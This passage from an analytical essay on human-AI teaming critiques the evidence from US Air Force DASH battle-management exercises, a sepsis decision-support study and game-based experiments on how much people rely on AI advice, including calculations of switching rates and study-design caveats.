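Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people in the third exercise, in September 2025, took around 19 minutes to produce a course of action and that 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

This compares the best of several tools with people's overall performance. The best crew might have done much better than 48%, and the average tool much worse than 97%. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its advantage, as with the best margin in the wildfire game.

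The people taking part faced difficult conditions. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the director told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of briefing material and one hour to work. Many had trained mainly for air operations, and one had no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The developers of the best tool had reorganised the briefing data and rewritten its descriptions in a form the software could use, but the published planning times don't appear to include this work.

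These accounts of the third exercise do not give the number of participants, the variation between crews, or the criteria for judging a plan viable. Most importantly for research on human-AI teams, they give no viability rate for people working with the AI tools. The planning times and viability rates they do give are measurements, but readers can't check them without the underlying data. Henley reports that trust rose during the exercise and quotes a participant who agreed, but gives no trust scores, so the reported rise is the organisers' interpretation.

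### Joining the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the tasks from the first three exercises in a larger exercise called MASH. One tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third built a complete plan. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley describes developers sitting behind the military staff and changing the tools in response to their comments.

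This arrangement helps improve the software but makes its effects harder to measure. One officer said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could now complete five or six. By then, the team had gained a week of practice and the tools had improved. Keeping one version fixed for a final comparison would show what that version contributed.

When the tools are joined, a mistake by one can also affect the next. A battle manager could prevent some failures by checking the result between steps, but this would take time. Published results don't show how often this happened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis was still under way and gave only the director's description of "initial trends".

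Another DASH exercise followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software assessed runs with and without the new tools as they happened. The article gives no performance figures, but these assessments may already give the Air Force much of the data needed for a more useful comparison.

### What changes between a game and a job

The carrier game, the sepsis study and the third DASH exercise have different strengths:

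| | Carrier game | Sepsis study | Third DASH exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | New to the game | Experienced doctors | Military staff, some working outside their training |
| Stakes | Score in a game | Simulated patient | Simulated combat |
| Preparation | Two practice games | Years of medical work | Military training and a briefing |
| Team | One person, two AI advisers | One doctor, one AI adviser | Crews with AI tools; crew size not published |
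| Main comparison | Games after good and bad results | Random assignment to kinds of advice | People and AI tools |

Professional experience does not remove reliance on poor advice. Applying Tejeda and colleagues' formula to the sepsis results, doctors who would otherwise have chosen another plan switched to the recommended one about 20% of the time:

(0.268 − 0.080) / (1 − 0.080) ≈ 0.20.

This is between the 5% for veterinary radiologists and the 35% and 44% for online volunteers in the one-step studies, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The rise in exact agreement was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Among the pathologists under time pressure, those with more experience relied less on AI, but they were also doing a task they knew well. A job title is a weak substitute for measuring skill at the task, because professionals may be working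 outside their training, as the military staff were.

All three studies also used simulated stakes. Real danger might make people check advice more carefully, or leave them too busy to check it. Being observed can also affect behaviour. One doctor in the sepsis study reported thinking longer because the AI felt like someone judging the decision. That feeling might fade after months of daily use, which a single session can't show. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies and found much more research on roles and coordination than on how teams improve over the long term.

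Larger teams add another difficulty, because one person may accept advice that another rejects. The US ASIST programme studied such teams by giving them AI advisers in Minecraft search-and-rescue missions. Researchers using this design need to record who received the advice, who acted on it and whether anyone objected. They also need enough teams, because thirty people in teams of three provide only ten independent results, however many decisions each team makes.

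Researchers could directly test whether game results apply to professionals by giving professionals and newcomers the same saved game positions, advice and time limits. If the two groups relied on the advice differently, the researchers could vary familiarity with the task to see whether expertise explained the difference.

### When the adviser is much stronger

Most advisers in the game studies are small programs trained for one task. The general AI systems of late 2026 are much more capable, can use many kinds of information and can answer questions about their advice. Findings about how often people should overrule an adviser, and how much adding a person helps the team, may therefore not apply to these newer systems.

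The sepsis results have the same limitation. The model recommended treatments by comparing each patient with 100 similar ones, using structured medical records, while the doctors also read examination findings and descriptions of scans. A general AI system could use those too, and could suggest conditional plans, which might reduce or eliminate the doctors' advantage.

Other findings depend less on the adviser's ability. Controllers rejected some of their own solutions when these were presented as advice, so people may reject advice even when it is as good as their own work. A delayed result still makes it hard to tell which decision caused a failure, and checking one recommendation still leaves less time for the next. Even with a strong adviser, agreement alone doesn't show that the advice changed someone's mind.

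Stronger advisers also make overreliance harder to study, because they give people fewer bad suggestions to follow. If an adviser made 42 suggestions over six carrier games, and each independently had a 99% chance of being right, about two-thirds of players would never see a mistake. An experimenter would need to recruit many more players or plant mistakes, and planted mistakes would have to stay rare for players to treat the adviser as they would outside the laboratory.
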